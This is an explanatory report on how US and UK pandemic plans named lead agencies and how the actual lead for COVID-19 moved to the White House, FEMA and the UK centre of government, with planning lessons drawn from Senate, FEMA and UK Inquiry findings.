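# Lead agencies in pandemic plans, who actually ran the COVID-19 response, and how to name a lead for an AI emergency

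## What a lead agency is, and whom the pandemic plans named

A lead agency is the government body that a law or an emergency plan puts in charge of the response to a particular kind of event. A flood or an epidemic involves many departments, and most governments decide beforehand which of them will convene the others. By January 2020 the United States had at least five laws, plans and strategies relevant to who would lead in a pandemic. The United Kingdom had a strategy for pandemic influenza, based on a general rule for all emergencies. Both countries had chosen their health department to lead, but in both the role moved elsewhere within weeks of COVID-19's arrival.

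Because the response can differ from the plan in this way, it helps to have separate terms for who leads each. The named lead is the body that a law or plan designates to direct or coordinate the response. The actual lead is the person or body that sets priorities and settles disputes once the emergency is under way. A handover is a transfer of the lead from one body to another during the emergency. Governments preparing for other emergencies, including one that a sudden advance in AI might cause, must also choose a lead, and the pandemic plans are useful for studying that choice because COVID-19 tested them severely.

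### Four meanings of "lead"

In an emergency plan "lead" can mean any of four things, and planners often run them together.

The mildest form of leadership is coordination. A coordinator brings together bodies that keep their own authority, finds out what each is doing and tries to get them to agree on priorities. It can call a meeting or take a dispute to someone more senior, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. The standard example is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates US federal disaster help. *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), by Congress's own research staff, the Congressional Research Service, likens the agency to a concierge for the federal government's resources. The service's earlier *Congressional Primer on Responding to Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2018) says FEMA is there to coordinate federal resources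 at the request of states and tribes, "not to be in the lead or take command".

Command is the authority to give an order that the recipient must obey, and officials normally have it only over subordinates in their own organisation. In a health emergency, the secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) may direct the Public Health Service and the department's other components, according to *HHS Legal Authorities Related to Disasters and Emergencies*, a list kept by the department's preparedness and response office (ASPR). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is one of those components, so the secretary can give its director an order. The secretary can only make a request of the secretary of transportation, who is a cabinet colleague.

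There are also legal powers over people, firms and budgets, such as the power to quarantine a traveller, close a school, requisition a warehouse or spend from a fund. These powers belong to whichever office the statute names, and listing them in a plan does not transfer them to another. The last element is public accountability, the duty to explain decisions to a legislature or to voters and to take the blame when they go wrong.

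When an American state orders a quarantine, the four can be split among different agencies and officials. The CDC issues guidance, and HHS, which is called "the lead", coordinates the federal side. The state health officer holds the power to quarantine and may depart from the CDC's guidance. The governor commands the state's agencies and answers to the state's voters, though they may still blame the president.

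Probably no department could hold all four in a pandemic, because the relevant powers are spread across many statutes and offices. In a federal country, even the head of government does not have them all. A plan is better judged by whether readers can tell which of the four the named lead has and who has the others.

### The American rules in January 2020

In 2006 Congress provided that in a public health emergency the secretary of HHS "shall lead all Federal public health and medical response". The provision is section 2801 of the Public Health Service Act, which appears in the US Code as *Public health and medical preparedness and response functions* (2021). It puts the secretary in charge of only the health and medical part of the federal response, and not of the states' responses. A severe pandemic also involves border controls, school closures and unemployment pay, which fall outside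 this role.

The second subsection, still in force in the U.S. Congress' *Public Health Service Act* (2025), requires the secretary to make an agreement with the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, and with any other relevant agency. Under that agreement, HHS takes "operational control" of emergency public health and medical assets, as necessary, in a public health emergency. Troops and military equipment stay under the secretary of defense. So Congress gave the secretary the lead outright but made command over other departments' assets depend on an agreement with them. Section 2801 has no clause on a handover.

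The Congressional Research Service (2008) warned that the secretary had limited means to pay for anything ineligible for help under the Stafford Act, which releases disaster funds through FEMA after a presidential declaration. It also noted concerns about how the then-new National Response Framework divided federal leadership.

That Framework is the general American guide to incidents of every kind, and its fourth edition came out in October 2019. *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response* (Lee, Horn and colleagues, 2022) explains that one agency, the lead federal agency, generally has charge of the federal response to an incident, and that federal work is also divided into emergency support functions, each with its own coordinating agency. HHS coordinates the eighth, public health and medical services (ESF-8). But under the Framework, "the President leads the Federal Government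 response effort" whatever the type of incident. On a strict reading, HHS was never more than the president's deputy for a pandemic, and a president could give the overall coordinating job to someone else without departing from the Framework.

The secretary of homeland security also had a claim to lead. President George W. Bush's 2003 directive on domestic incidents made the secretary the principal federal official for managing them, as the trade journal Domestic Preparedness recounted, though without power to direct other departments. A later directive, Presidential Policy Directive 44, provides for choosing a lead federal agency when the president has not declared a disaster. The government has not published that directive, so its content is known mainly through FEMA's summaries.

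The most detailed public plan was DHS's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plans* (2017), from the Department of Homeland Security. Its planners assumed that HHS would lead, and they set out a sequence:

1. A local or state health agency detects the outbreak and leads the response in its own area.
2. If the state needs federal health support, HHS becomes the lead agency on the federal side.
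3. The HHS assistant secretary for preparedness and response, consulting other agencies, decides whether the incident needs coordination across departments. One ground for deciding so is that HHS has run short of capacity to manage the incident.
4. HHS then notifies the other departments and, if the incident is large enough, sets up a Unified Coordination Group. An HHS official may head this group with a deputy from FEMA or another agency, and it may sit at HHS, at the CDC or at FEMA's national coordination centre.

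The annex also splits the lead by type of incident. HHS leads on human disease inside the country, whether natural or deliberate. The State Department shares the lead with HHS for a natural outbreak abroad that may reach the United States, and leads alone for a deliberate one. The FBI leads on preventing and investigating attacks. Every agency keeps its own statutory authority and may take independent emergency action within it.

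The annex's only provision for a handover is a note beneath its table of lead agencies that FEMA "may be called upon to lead" or to give extra coordination support in complex incidents. The note doesn't specify who would make that call or what would prompt it. Elsewhere, DHS's planners allowed for another agency to take a "lead coordinating role" while HHS kept its health and medical functions. They had foreseen that HHS might need to share or give up the overall lead, but they had not written down how it would do so.

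Although the pandemic plans gave FEMA a supporting role, a Stafford Act declaration gave it money and the power to task other agencies. Without a declaration, the Economy Act governs most support between agencies, which in practice means that one agency pays another for its help. With one, the president may direct any federal agency to use its resources in support of the states, with or without repayment. A standing executive order delegates that authority to FEMA, which uses it by issuing "mission assignments" to other agencies. These assignments are about as close as American disaster law comes to command across departments. But a declaration did not automatically make FEMA the lead. According to Lee and colleagues, the CDC remained the lead federal agency when the president declared emergencies in New York and New Jersey over West Nile virus.

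FEMA's 2018 Pandemic Crisis Action Plan (PanCAP) applied the existing authorities to a pandemic and had HHS lead the federal response, a broader task than the "public health and medical response" of section 2801. FEMA later assessed that the plan had not envisioned FEMA leading a whole-of-government response under the Stafford Act or managing medical supplies for the states. The 2018 National Biodefense Strategy and its accompanying presidential memorandum made the HHS secretary chair of the structure for carrying out the strategy. The chair's job was coordination in the sense given above, and it involved overseeing a strategy rather than running an incident.

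### The British rules

British law names no lead for a pandemic. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 does not assign that role to any department. It requires local bodies, including councils, the emergency services and parts of the health service, to assess risks and plan for them. It also lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when existing law is insufficient, subject to Parliament's approval.

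The UK chooses a lead department for each risk through an administrative arrangement called the lead government department (LGD) model. The model long predates COVID-19, and officials rewrote it in 2025. Its fullest statement between the start of the pandemic and that rewrite is the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, updated in August 2023. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, designates the lead, usually the department that already makes policy in the field. The Treasury, for example, leads on disruption to financial services. The lead department starts identifying and assessing the risk long before any emergency, and is also responsible for prevention, planning, response and recovery. Its senior official answers to the secretary of state, who answers to Parliament.

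The British model makes clear who is answerable for a risk, but gives the lead department little power to command others. The lead department does not take sole responsibility for the risk. It identifies the other departments with a part to play, makes sure that roles are clear and coordinates the work. The health secretary had strong powers over the public in England, including the power to make regulations against the spread of infection under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, but none over fellow ministers.

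The model allows the lead to change, chiefly between phases. In England the environment department leads the response to a flood and the department for local government leads the recovery. If it is unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on the choice and leads until one is chosen. Neither provision quite covers an emergency that starts with the right department in the lead but grows too large for it. The UK Government list does provide for this in severe storms, where the Cabinet Office coordinates from the outset if it expects effects across many sectors. The list has no such rule for natural outbreaks of human disease, for which the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) is the lead for England at every stage.

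Ministers use COBR, a system of crisis meetings named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, to settle questions that cross departments. COBR has no statutory powers of its own. Its decisions are binding because the ministers who attend hold the powers and have agreed to use them. The 2013 edition of the Cabinet Office's concept of operations graded emergencies by severity. The lead department would direct the response to a serious emergency through COBR, and the prime minister would lead the response to a catastrophic one. This was the closest thing in British doctrine to a rule for moving the lead to a higher level, and it applied to emergencies in general.

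The plan specifically for pandemics was the 2011 *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy*, which the Department of Health issued jointly with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The department, which became DHSC in 2018, was the named lead. The planners had influenza in mind.

### Why neither health department had the whole country

In the United States, the states hold most public health powers because the Constitution gives the federal government a limited list of powers and leaves the rest to them. Those include the general authority to protect health and safety, called the police power, which the Supreme Court relied on in 1905 when it upheld compulsory vaccination in Massachusetts. Federal quarantine law rests mainly on the power over foreign and interstate commerce, so it concerns disease that crosses a national or state border. DHS planners therefore treated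 state and local health agencies as having primary authority, and expected their quarantine and movement rules to differ in places from CDC guidance. In the United Kingdom, Parliament gave responsibility for health to the devolved governments it created in 1998 for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland and Northern Ireland had already run their own health services since 1948. Parliament could legally take this responsibility back, whereas Congress could not take the police power from the states. DHSC leads on outbreaks for England, and each of the other three governments leads in its own territory.

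| Law or plan | Date | Named lead | The lead's legal power over other bodies | Provision for a handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Public Health Service Act, section 2801 | 2006 | HHS secretary, for the federal health and medical response | Operational control of emergency health assets, by interagency agreement; none over the armed forces | None |
| US: Biological Incident Annex | 2017 | HHS for human disease in the country; State Department and FBI for some other cases | None added; each agency keeps its own authority | FEMA may lead in complex incidents; no trigger or decision-maker in the note |
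| US: Pandemic Crisis Action Plan | 2018 | HHS | None added; the plan applies existing authorities | Plan not public; under its March 2020 adaptation HHS could ask FEMA for coordination support and keep the health lead |
| US: National Biodefense Strategy and its memorandum | 2018 | HHS secretary, as chair | A coordinating role | Does not arise: the chair oversees a strategy |
| US: National Response Framework, fourth edition | 2019 | President overall; HHS coordinates ESF-8 | President may direct federal agencies after a Stafford Act declaration; HHS coordinates | President leads whatever the incident |
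| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | 2004 | None for pandemics | Ministers may make temporary emergency regulations | None |
| UK: Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy | 2011 | Department of Health (later DHSC) | None over other departments | Relied on the general arrangements for COBR |
| UK: lead government department model | Before 2020; restated 2023 | DHSC for outbreaks in England; devolved governments elsewhere | None; the lead coordinates | Lead may change between phases; prime minister leads in a catastrophic emergency under the 2013 concept of operations |

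## Choosing a lead with enough reach: the US health department, the White House and FEMA

American planners had expected the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to lead the federal response to a pandemic. Between 29 January and 20 March 2020, President Trump put the HHS secretary, then the vice president and then FEMA in charge of the COVID-19 response. In January 2021, President Biden gave the job to a White House team. The fullest account of the early changes is *Historically Unprepared* (2022), which the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee wrote after more than 90 interviews and briefings. The witnesses were recalling events from a year or two earlier and some had reputations to defend, so a point on which officials from rival agencies agree deserves more weight than any one official's version.

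The White House's National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, coordinated the agencies for the second half of January. On 29 January, Trump announced the White House Coronavirus Task Force, which began as a committee of twelve senior officials from the NSC and several departments.

| Date | Lead on paper | Who gained authority | Who lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2020 | HHS Secretary Alex Azar, as chair of the Task Force | Azar, who gained a cabinet-level forum but no power over other departments | The assistant secretaries who had been meeting daily under the NSC |
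| 26 February 2020 | Vice President Mike Pence for the whole government; HHS still lead federal agency | Pence's office, over priorities and public messages | Azar, who kept the title of chairman; the NSC's staff; the CDC, over its own announcements |
| 13 March 2020 | HHS, under Pence | FEMA, which could now spend disaster funds and give tasks to other agencies | Nobody on paper |
| 18–20 March 2020 | FEMA, on behalf of the Task Force | FEMA, over supplies and day-to-day operations | HHS, which kept the lead on health questions |
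| June 2020 | HHS for most interagency working groups, with FEMA still active | HHS | FEMA |
| 20 January 2021 | White House COVID-19 Response Team | Jeffrey Zients, its coordinator | Trump's Task Force, which ended |

### HHS in the chair

Matthew Pottinger, the deputy national security adviser, told the Senate committee that by late January the coordination needed someone more senior than an assistant secretary. That was the argument for making Azar chair of the Task Force. Though he was the chair, Azar told the committee that a White House official always ran the Task Force, because "no Cabinet secretary can command the efforts of peer Cabinet colleagues". His job was to coordinate, and he gained no new subordinates when he became chair.

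Azar did command the CDC and ASPR, but the confusion inside HHS was at least as bad. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary heading ASPR, conceded that there was "ambiguity" about who was in charge. When hospitals asked Melissa Harvey, the director of health systems work at the Department of Homeland Security, who was leading on supplies, she was unsure whether it was ASPR or the CDC.

The problem became acute during the evacuation of 1,137 Americans from Hubei province and from the cruise ship Diamond Princess. The State Department had authority until a plane landed in the United States. After that, officials at State, the CDC and HHS's office for children and families believed that ASPR was in charge, while ASPR's officials believed they were supporting the others. HHS lawyers had classed the Wuhan flights as an evacuation and quarantine, which made them the CDC's responsibility, but according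 to the CDC nobody told it. Kadlec recalled that he almost "came to blows" with a senior CDC official over the ship's passengers. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's deputy director, recalled that early February was taken up with repatriation and airports, and that it was hard to get attention for supplies or for slowing the spread at home.

On 10 February, at HHS's request, FEMA sent the department a planning team led by Josh Dozor, one of FEMA's senior response officials. By mid-March more than 50 FEMA staff were working there. Kevin Yeskey, Kadlec's deputy, said HHS had invited FEMA because it had little experience coordinating other departments. The slides in HHS's *COVID-19 (2019-nCoV)* (2020) show that on 12 February the department's planners still assumed HHS would lead the whole government's response.

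### The vice president takes over

Trump announced on 26 February that Pence would lead the response. Azar learned of the decision that evening. The CDC director and Kadlec found out shortly before the announcement, and several other officials found out from the press. Coordination moved from the NSC to the vice president's office, and Azar told the Senate committee that his involvement declined.

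Officials disagreed about how well this worked. Pete Gaynor, the FEMA administrator, liked having direct access to the person making the decisions. Paul Mango, a deputy chief of staff at HHS, said that Pence often asked for more data before deciding. Officials lower down were more critical. Larry Kerr, who worked on the response, said that he and his colleagues received instructions without enough context to carry them out, though he agreed that the pandemic had become too big for HHS. Kyle McGowan, then the CDC's chief of staff, said he would come to work not knowing who was reporting upwards that day.

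The White House left Kadlec, the ASPR, off the original Task Force, inadvertently according to Azar, and added him later. On 2 March HHS put him in charge of its department-wide response, which he learned from a Politico article. Then Pence's chief of staff asked Olivia Troye, the vice president's adviser on the virus, to keep him out of Task Force meetings. Troye gave the committee no definite reason, but she recalled that he had been "very vocal" about the national stockpile running out. So for at least part of March, the official running HHS's response was absent from the meetings where the White House set its priorities.

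### From the disaster declaration to FEMA

On 13 March Trump declared a nationwide emergency under the Stafford Act, which made FEMA's disaster fund available. He wrote that Gaynor would coordinate and direct other agencies in providing assistance under the Act, subject to HHS's "role as the lead Federal agency". The U.S. government's adapted version of PanCAP, the 2018 pandemic plan, was dated the same day and had Pence leading the overall effort, with HHS as lead federal agency. David Bibo, another senior FEMA official, called the next few days "a stormy period". Two statutes now applied, and nobody had settled which agency would be "first among equals".

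Trump put FEMA in charge of operational coordination on 18 March. Gaynor went to the White House that day to brief Pence and others on FEMA's capacity, and when he returned, Trump told him to "take over". At a third meeting, Gaynor asked whether FEMA would be supporting HHS and was told it would not. He had expected a supporting role, and some of his staff thought FEMA should keep to one. Dozor and his HHS counterparts worked out the new structure on a whiteboard, which he described as "a surreal experience reorganizing the government in two hours".

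Eight HHS task forces, covering areas such as testing and the supply chain, moved to FEMA's National Response Coordination Center. On 20 March the two agencies formed a Unified Coordination Group to make joint decisions, mostly about scarce equipment. Gaynor led it, and the other principals were the assistant secretary for health, the head of the CDC's influenza division, and Kadlec.

FEMA's new role carried less authority than the title "lead federal agency" suggests. According to its advisory of 22 March, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Pandemic* (2020), FEMA led operations on behalf of the Task Force, "which oversees the whole-of-government response". HHS kept the lead on health questions, and Dozor says it "always sat at head of table". Pence's Task Force was therefore the actual lead from 26 February, whichever agency held the title.

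On 15 June HHS took back the task forces, by then reduced to five working groups, so that FEMA could prepare for the hurricane season. FEMA kept paying for much of the response, and Lee and colleagues still described its role as leading in February 2022. On his first day in office, Biden set up the White House team under Zients rather than give either agency the overall lead. He also raised FEMA's share of states' eligible emergency costs from 75% to 100%.

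### How much of this the planners had foreseen

FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021) assesses the agency's own work up to September 2020, based on 244 interviews and more than 7,000 survey responses. Its first finding is that an effective response was harder to coordinate because the plans did not provide for FEMA as lead. FEMA's regional offices either had no pandemic plan or had one in which FEMA was not the lead.

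Senior officials told the assessors that the lines of authority were clear, but many people working under them disagreed. Some were still following the announcement of 13 March because nobody had told them about the conversation of 18 March. Each task force had a lead from FEMA and one from another agency, but members didn't know whether the two were equals or one was the other's deputy. FEMA took two to three weeks to define how the task forces fitted into its coordination centre. Leaders at the centre said the supply chain and data task forces often took orders directly from the White House, sometimes in addition to orders from the head of the centre, but FEMA's senior leaders believed the centre had been included.

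Part of the confusion was legal. Presidential Policy Directive 44 covers the lead federal agency only until the president makes a Stafford Act declaration, and FEMA found no rule in it for what happens to the previous lead agency after that. HHS may therefore have stopped being the lead agency on 13 March, the same day that Trump, the adapted plan and a press release (FEMA, 2020) all named it as the lead.

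Even so, the plans came closer to the eventual arrangement than FEMA's finding suggests. The 2018 PanCAP set triggers for moving between phases, with a sample coordination structure for each, according to a fact sheet FEMA (2020) issued on 4 March. Lee and colleagues point out that the adapted version let HHS ask FEMA for coordination support, and also provided that widespread transmission or a Stafford Act declaration might require a Unified Coordination Group at FEMA's centre. Trump made the declaration on 13 March, and such a group was at work a week later. "All the options in the PanCAP anticipated FEMA playing some sort of role," Bibo told the Senate committee.

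The White House mostly adapted the plan rather than discarding it. The plan had left HHS to ask for help with coordination. Instead, the president took coordination away from HHS, and FEMA was given a higher rank than planned.

### Why HHS lost the lead

Officials at both agencies say that HHS ran out of people. By Kadlec's count, ASPR had about 800 staff and FEMA about 20,000. ASPR had four to six people in each regional office, while FEMA had 150 to 200. The CDC had no regional offices. HHS as a whole was large, but ASPR could not draft staff from the rest of the department. HHS was also short of money. The Senate committee found that one of its two emergency funds held about $50,000 when the outbreak began and the other about $105 million. Gaynor thought HHS was "treading water" by mid-March.

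These figures explain why FEMA had to do much of the work, but they don't fully explain why it had to lead. HHS was still in charge when the declaration of 13 March released FEMA's money, and FEMA had been lending staff to HHS since February and could have lent more. However, once FEMA provided most of the field staff and contacts with the states, HHS would have been running the response through another agency. Gaynor went further and said that the response "would have failed" under the original plan, though as FEMA's administrator he was not a neutral judge.

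HHS also had little control over other departments. Responding to a pandemic that closed schools took more than health officials, and as Yeskey put it, "HHS cannot coordinate the Department of Education." In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that HHS had not made the agreement Congress required in 2006 on control of other departments' medical assets. HHS had also not used a 2022 provision that lets it request other departments' support. HHS officials told GAO that the National Response Framework was sufficient, that taking control of other agencies' assets conflicted with its collaborative approach, and that no agency had ever refused a request.

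If every department said yes when HHS asked, the missing agreement can't have done much harm in 2020. It would have covered only medical assets, so it would not have helped with schools. HHS seems to have had less trouble with refusals than with bringing departments together and setting priorities among them, which takes practice and staff as well as legal power. The dispute between the CDC and ASPR also suggests that legal power was not enough, since Azar had authority over both and the confusion persisted.

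Presidential politics explains the February change better than the March one. Kadlec told the committee that Trump had lost confidence in Azar because of the CDC's failures in testing and containment. Troye said the White House was worried about mixed messages and wanted full control of the messaging. The day before the change, a CDC official had warned the public to expect significant disruption to daily life. Joe Grogan, who ran the White House Domestic Policy Council, gave a more flattering reason. He said the virus was going to affect "all of American life" and that Pence, a former governor, understood what governors needed. Azar said he had supported the idea of a full-time White House coordinator. All of these accounts may be true. But a vice president has no field staff and no disaster fund, so a shortage of operational capacity can't have been the main reason for choosing one.

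Biden, like Trump, put the overall coordinator in the White House, even though he had appointed a new health secretary and had no CDC test failure during his own term to punish. CBS News noted that the Senate report traced several of its findings to systemic problems known long before Trump took office.

The lead most likely moved to Pence because of lost confidence and a wish to control the message, while operations moved to FEMA because HHS lacked staff and reach. A careful reader of the plans could have spotted HHS's limits in January 2020 by asking how many people the named lead could put into the field within a week, how much it could spend before Congress voted new money, and whether it could assign work to other departments. HHS did badly on all three. FEMA did well, but it depended on a presidential declaration for money and for the power to assign work.

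### What divided leadership did to the supply of protective equipment

The causes of the mask and gown shortage predated the changes of lead agency. In January 2020, the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies, held 12.5 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks), many of them expired. The CDC had estimated that health workers would need at least 1.7 to 3.5 billion in a pandemic, according to the Senate committee. No choice of lead agency could have made up that shortfall by March. New orders were also late, partly because Kadlec had no money for contracts in January and February. The government signed its first large N95 contracts on 21 March, initially ordering 598 million respirators. Manufacturers delivered less than 2% of them in May.

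Leadership is more fairly judged by how officials shared out the equipment they had. Through March, they divided the stockpile's supplies among the states by population. New York received about 20% of the surgical masks it had requested, California 17.5% of the N95s it had requested and New Jersey less than 5%. Wyoming received more than ten times as many N95s as it had requested, and North Dakota, which had requested none, received over 73,000.

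Azar saw the problem, and on 20 March he texted Kadlec to suggest a surge of equipment to New York City, because by his figures New York had 90% of new cases. "But not my call," he added, and in a second message, "anything I say is not an order." Two days after the handover, the health secretary was making suggestions about a stockpile that his own department ran. The population rule lasted until 19 April, when the stockpile sent out the last of the protective equipment it was holding for states.

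Officials were following that rule before FEMA took over, so divided leadership did not create it, though it may well have helped the rule survive for another month. FEMA says instead that the Unified Coordination Group weighed cases, deaths and available intensive care beds when allocating supplies. The two accounts may concern different stocks of equipment, but FEMA could not tell the Senate staff specifically how it had calculated its decisions.

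The White House took part in the supply effort through a task force assembled by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and adviser. About a dozen volunteers on the task force, mostly in their twenties, sifted through a thousand leads on equipment and passed the best to FEMA's buyers for final approval, according to WISH-TV's *Reports*. Some came from private equity and consulting firms and had little or no experience of health care or procurement, according to Flaherty (2020), in *FEMA relied on inexperienced volunteers to find coronavirus protective equipment*. FEMA formally kept its authority over purchases, but one volunteer complained to Congress that the group had been told to prioritize tips from a list of VIPs, which included conservative media personalities. These tips were no more successful than others and took up a good deal of time.

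Six administration officials confirmed key parts of the complaint to The Washington Post (report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2020). Kushner replied that the programme had "sourced tens of millions of masks and essential PPE in record time". Both accounts could be true, because the volunteers were only a small part of his task force. The arrangement also made it less clear who was accountable. The House Homeland Security and Oversight Committees had to write to FEMA to find out what part Kushner was playing in managing its supply operations.

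### Whether the handover to FEMA helped

Several officials with no stake in FEMA's reputation thought putting it in charge had helped. Steve Adams, the director of the stockpile, told the Senate committee that urgent requests went through one FEMA centre instead of several layers of approval. Nicholas Uehlecke, an adviser to Azar, said the move "had to happen" because FEMA had the resources for procurement. California's emergency director told Congress that FEMA had worked to be "incredibly responsive", given how late it had taken over.

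FEMA also did things that HHS was poorly equipped to do, but the work strained its own staff for a long time. Under Project Airbridge, 249 flights brought more than 1.7 billion items of medical supplies into the country between 29 March and 30 June 2020. A shipment took about five days by air instead of 30 to 45 by sea. But FEMA had no central system that covered supplies from outside the agency, so states had poor information about what was coming and when.

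The change also caused problems. Yeskey said that FEMA at first decided alone where medical supplies should go, though it lacked the skills to do so. HHS officials then set up a panel from FEMA, ASPR and the Department of Defense, after which "things moved quickly". Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they had struggled to follow the new structure and to see where they were needed. McGowan called the constant changes in who was in charge one of the biggest failings of the response.

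McGowan objects to repeated changes of lead, but that doesn't show FEMA was the wrong choice. The handover probably improved logistics within a few weeks. It did much less for health policy, where HHS and the White House still made the decisions. This judgement is tentative because it rests on officials' memories rather than on delivery times measured before and after 18 March.

Much of the harm came from the timing. HHS had been asking for FEMA's help since early February, and Trump could have given FEMA the operational lead then, or at the latest in the declaration of 13 March, when he confirmed HHS instead. FEMA reorganised the response in the month that the United States passed 100,000 confirmed cases, the most of any country. Planners could have specified beforehand that FEMA would take over operations as soon as the president made a Stafford Act declaration for a pandemic, while HHS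 continued to decide health questions. That would have led to much the same structure, without five days of doubt about who was in charge and with far less confusion in the following weeks.

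## Deciding when the head of government's office takes over: the UK in 2020

In the United States, President Trump could hand day-to-day operations to FEMA. The British government had no equivalent agency, so when the COVID-19 response became too big for the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) to lead, the lead could only go to the centre of government, meaning the prime minister, his office at 10 Downing Street (No 10) and the Cabinet Office. Boris Johnson took over in early March 2020 and spent the next three months changing the committees through which he led the response.

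The fullest account is Hallett (2025), *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, chairs this independent public inquiry. She could check witnesses' accounts against notes and WhatsApp messages from 2020, so her findings have a firmer basis than those of the American reports, which relied on interviews. The record still has gaps because many of those involved failed to keep their messages and some deliberately deleted them.

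### From COBR to the Covid-19 Taskforce

Ministers first met about the virus in COBR, the Cabinet Office's crisis meeting, on 24 January 2020. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired the early meetings because his department was the named lead. Johnson did not chair any of the first five. He took the chair on 2 March, according to *UK government coronavirus decision making*, a timeline by the Institute for Government, a London think tank. From then on he made the main strategic decisions himself, and Hallett writes that the lead government department (LGD) model "fell away".

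COBR suits short emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks. Alex Thomas, a former senior civil servant now at the Institute for Government, describes it in his *Expert Report for the UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry* (2023) as mainly a place to share information and coordinate. By March, people in government doubted that COBR could "bear the weight of the whole-of-government effort", but they had nothing ready to replace it.

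On 13 March Sir Mark Sedwill, the cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, advised Johnson to set up four ministerial implementation groups, which started three days later. Hancock chaired the group on health, and Michael Gove, the minister for the Cabinet Office, chaired the one on public services. The chancellor, Rishi Sunak, chaired the economic group, and the foreign secretary, Dominic Raab, chaired the international one. Each group could make decisions for the whole government in its field, and its chair brought harder questions to a daily 9.15 meeting with Johnson. Formally, COBR still decided strategy, but by May the daily meeting had largely replaced it.

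The groups were meant to take work off the prime minister. Johnson told the Inquiry that "so many decisions were proving so difficult and so sensitive" that they came to him anyway. The four groups' remits also overlapped, so they duplicated some work.

In April Johnson fell seriously ill with COVID-19. Raab deputised for him and began meeting Gove, Hancock and Sunak as a "Quad", and Johnson kept the meetings going after he recovered. The Quad worked out how to ease the first lockdown, and the formal committees then approved the plan. A parliamentary report said that press stories about the Quad raised questions of "a parallel governance structure".

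The lasting arrangement came from a review in May by Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, and Martin Reynolds, Johnson's principal private secretary. They proposed replacing the four groups with two cabinet committees, one for strategy (Covid-S) and one for operations (Covid-O). A single unit in the Cabinet Office, the Covid-19 Taskforce, would advise both.

| Structure | Dates | Chair or head | What it did |
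|---|---|---|---|
| COBR under DHSC's lead | From 24 January 2020 to the end of February | Hancock | Coordinated the early response |
| COBR under the prime minister | From 2 March to about 10 May 2020 | Johnson | Decided strategy, including the first lockdown |
| Four ministerial implementation groups | From 16 March to about the end of May 2020 | Hancock, Gove, Sunak and Raab | Took decisions on health, public services, the economy and international matters |
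| Daily 9.15 meeting | From mid-March to 15 May 2020, then as a "dashboard" meeting | Johnson, or Raab during his illness | Oversaw the whole response and prepared decisions for COBR or the cabinet |
| Quad | From April 2020 | Raab, then Johnson | Agreed how to ease the first lockdown |
| Covid-O | From 29 May 2020 to September 2022 | Usually Gove | Oversaw delivery; decided on England's second lockdown |
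| Covid-S | From 4 June 2020 to September 2022 | Johnson | Set overall strategy |
| Covid-19 Taskforce | From late May 2020 to 31 March 2022 | Senior officials | Advised Johnson and both committees |

From January until the Taskforce was set up, no team in the government had the job of collecting the health, economic and social evidence and explaining the downsides of each option to ministers. The Taskforce took on that job. It also gave Johnson one set of advice, replacing the separate advice he had been getting from No 10 and the Cabinet Office. Hallett and Thomas both think decisions improved as a result, though slowly.

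MacNamara told the Inquiry that by relying on one small team, the government lost "the richness of the balancing arguments" that other departments would have supplied. Taskforce officials took Johnson through a decision in small meetings and then, as she saw it, argued for a particular course in the committees. The Institute for Government notes that the Inquiry also criticised the taskforce as closed to outside voices.

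The full cabinet mostly approved decisions the smaller groups had already made. Johnson and Sunak both told the Inquiry that the cabinet took the key decisions, but the order of events doesn't support them. COBR decided on the first lockdown, and the cabinet discussed it only after the public announcement. Ministers got the plan for easing that lockdown the day before it was published. Covid-O decided on England's second lockdown, and the cabinet heard about it a few hours before the public did, when the media were already discussing it. The need for speed was a fair excuse in March but a poor one for the easing plan, which the government had had weeks to prepare.

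Weak ideas got further because fewer ministers were asking questions. MacNamara had to stop a proposal that would have reopened schools under varying conditions, as an experiment, without telling people why.

### How much the government asked of DHSC

Hancock told the Inquiry that his department was doing things that "ought to be done by other departments or at the centre". But Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his evening notes that in January Hancock was "desperate to own & lead" the response.

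Hallett found that Hancock had given No 10 and the Cabinet Office unjustified assurances that DHSC could cope, and that Sir Chris Wormald, the department's top official, had failed to correct them (Markson, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). Some people in No 10 had doubts, and Munira Mirza, who ran its policy unit, warned Gove in March that the department was overwhelmed. But Hancock chaired the implementation group on health, so other ministers had little chance to question DHSC about ventilators or protective equipment. Gove agreed that there was "a danger in having a department mark its own homework", and Wormald also accepted that the groups lacked independence. No 10 did not realise the extent of the department's problems until April.

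HHS, by contrast, had asked for help early, so a rule that the head of government's office must step in when the lead department asks might have worked in the US. It would not have helped in Britain, where the lead department was reporting that all was well.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blamed the LGD model as well as the people. Its *Module 1* (2024) found the model fundamentally unsuited to whole-system emergencies, which reach most parts of government and society at once. In the Inquiry's *Statement by the Chair on the Module 1 Report* (2024), Hallett described the institutions responsible for emergency planning as "labyrinthine in their complexity". Her 2025 report goes further and calls the model "fatally flawed" for both preparing for the pandemic and responding to it.

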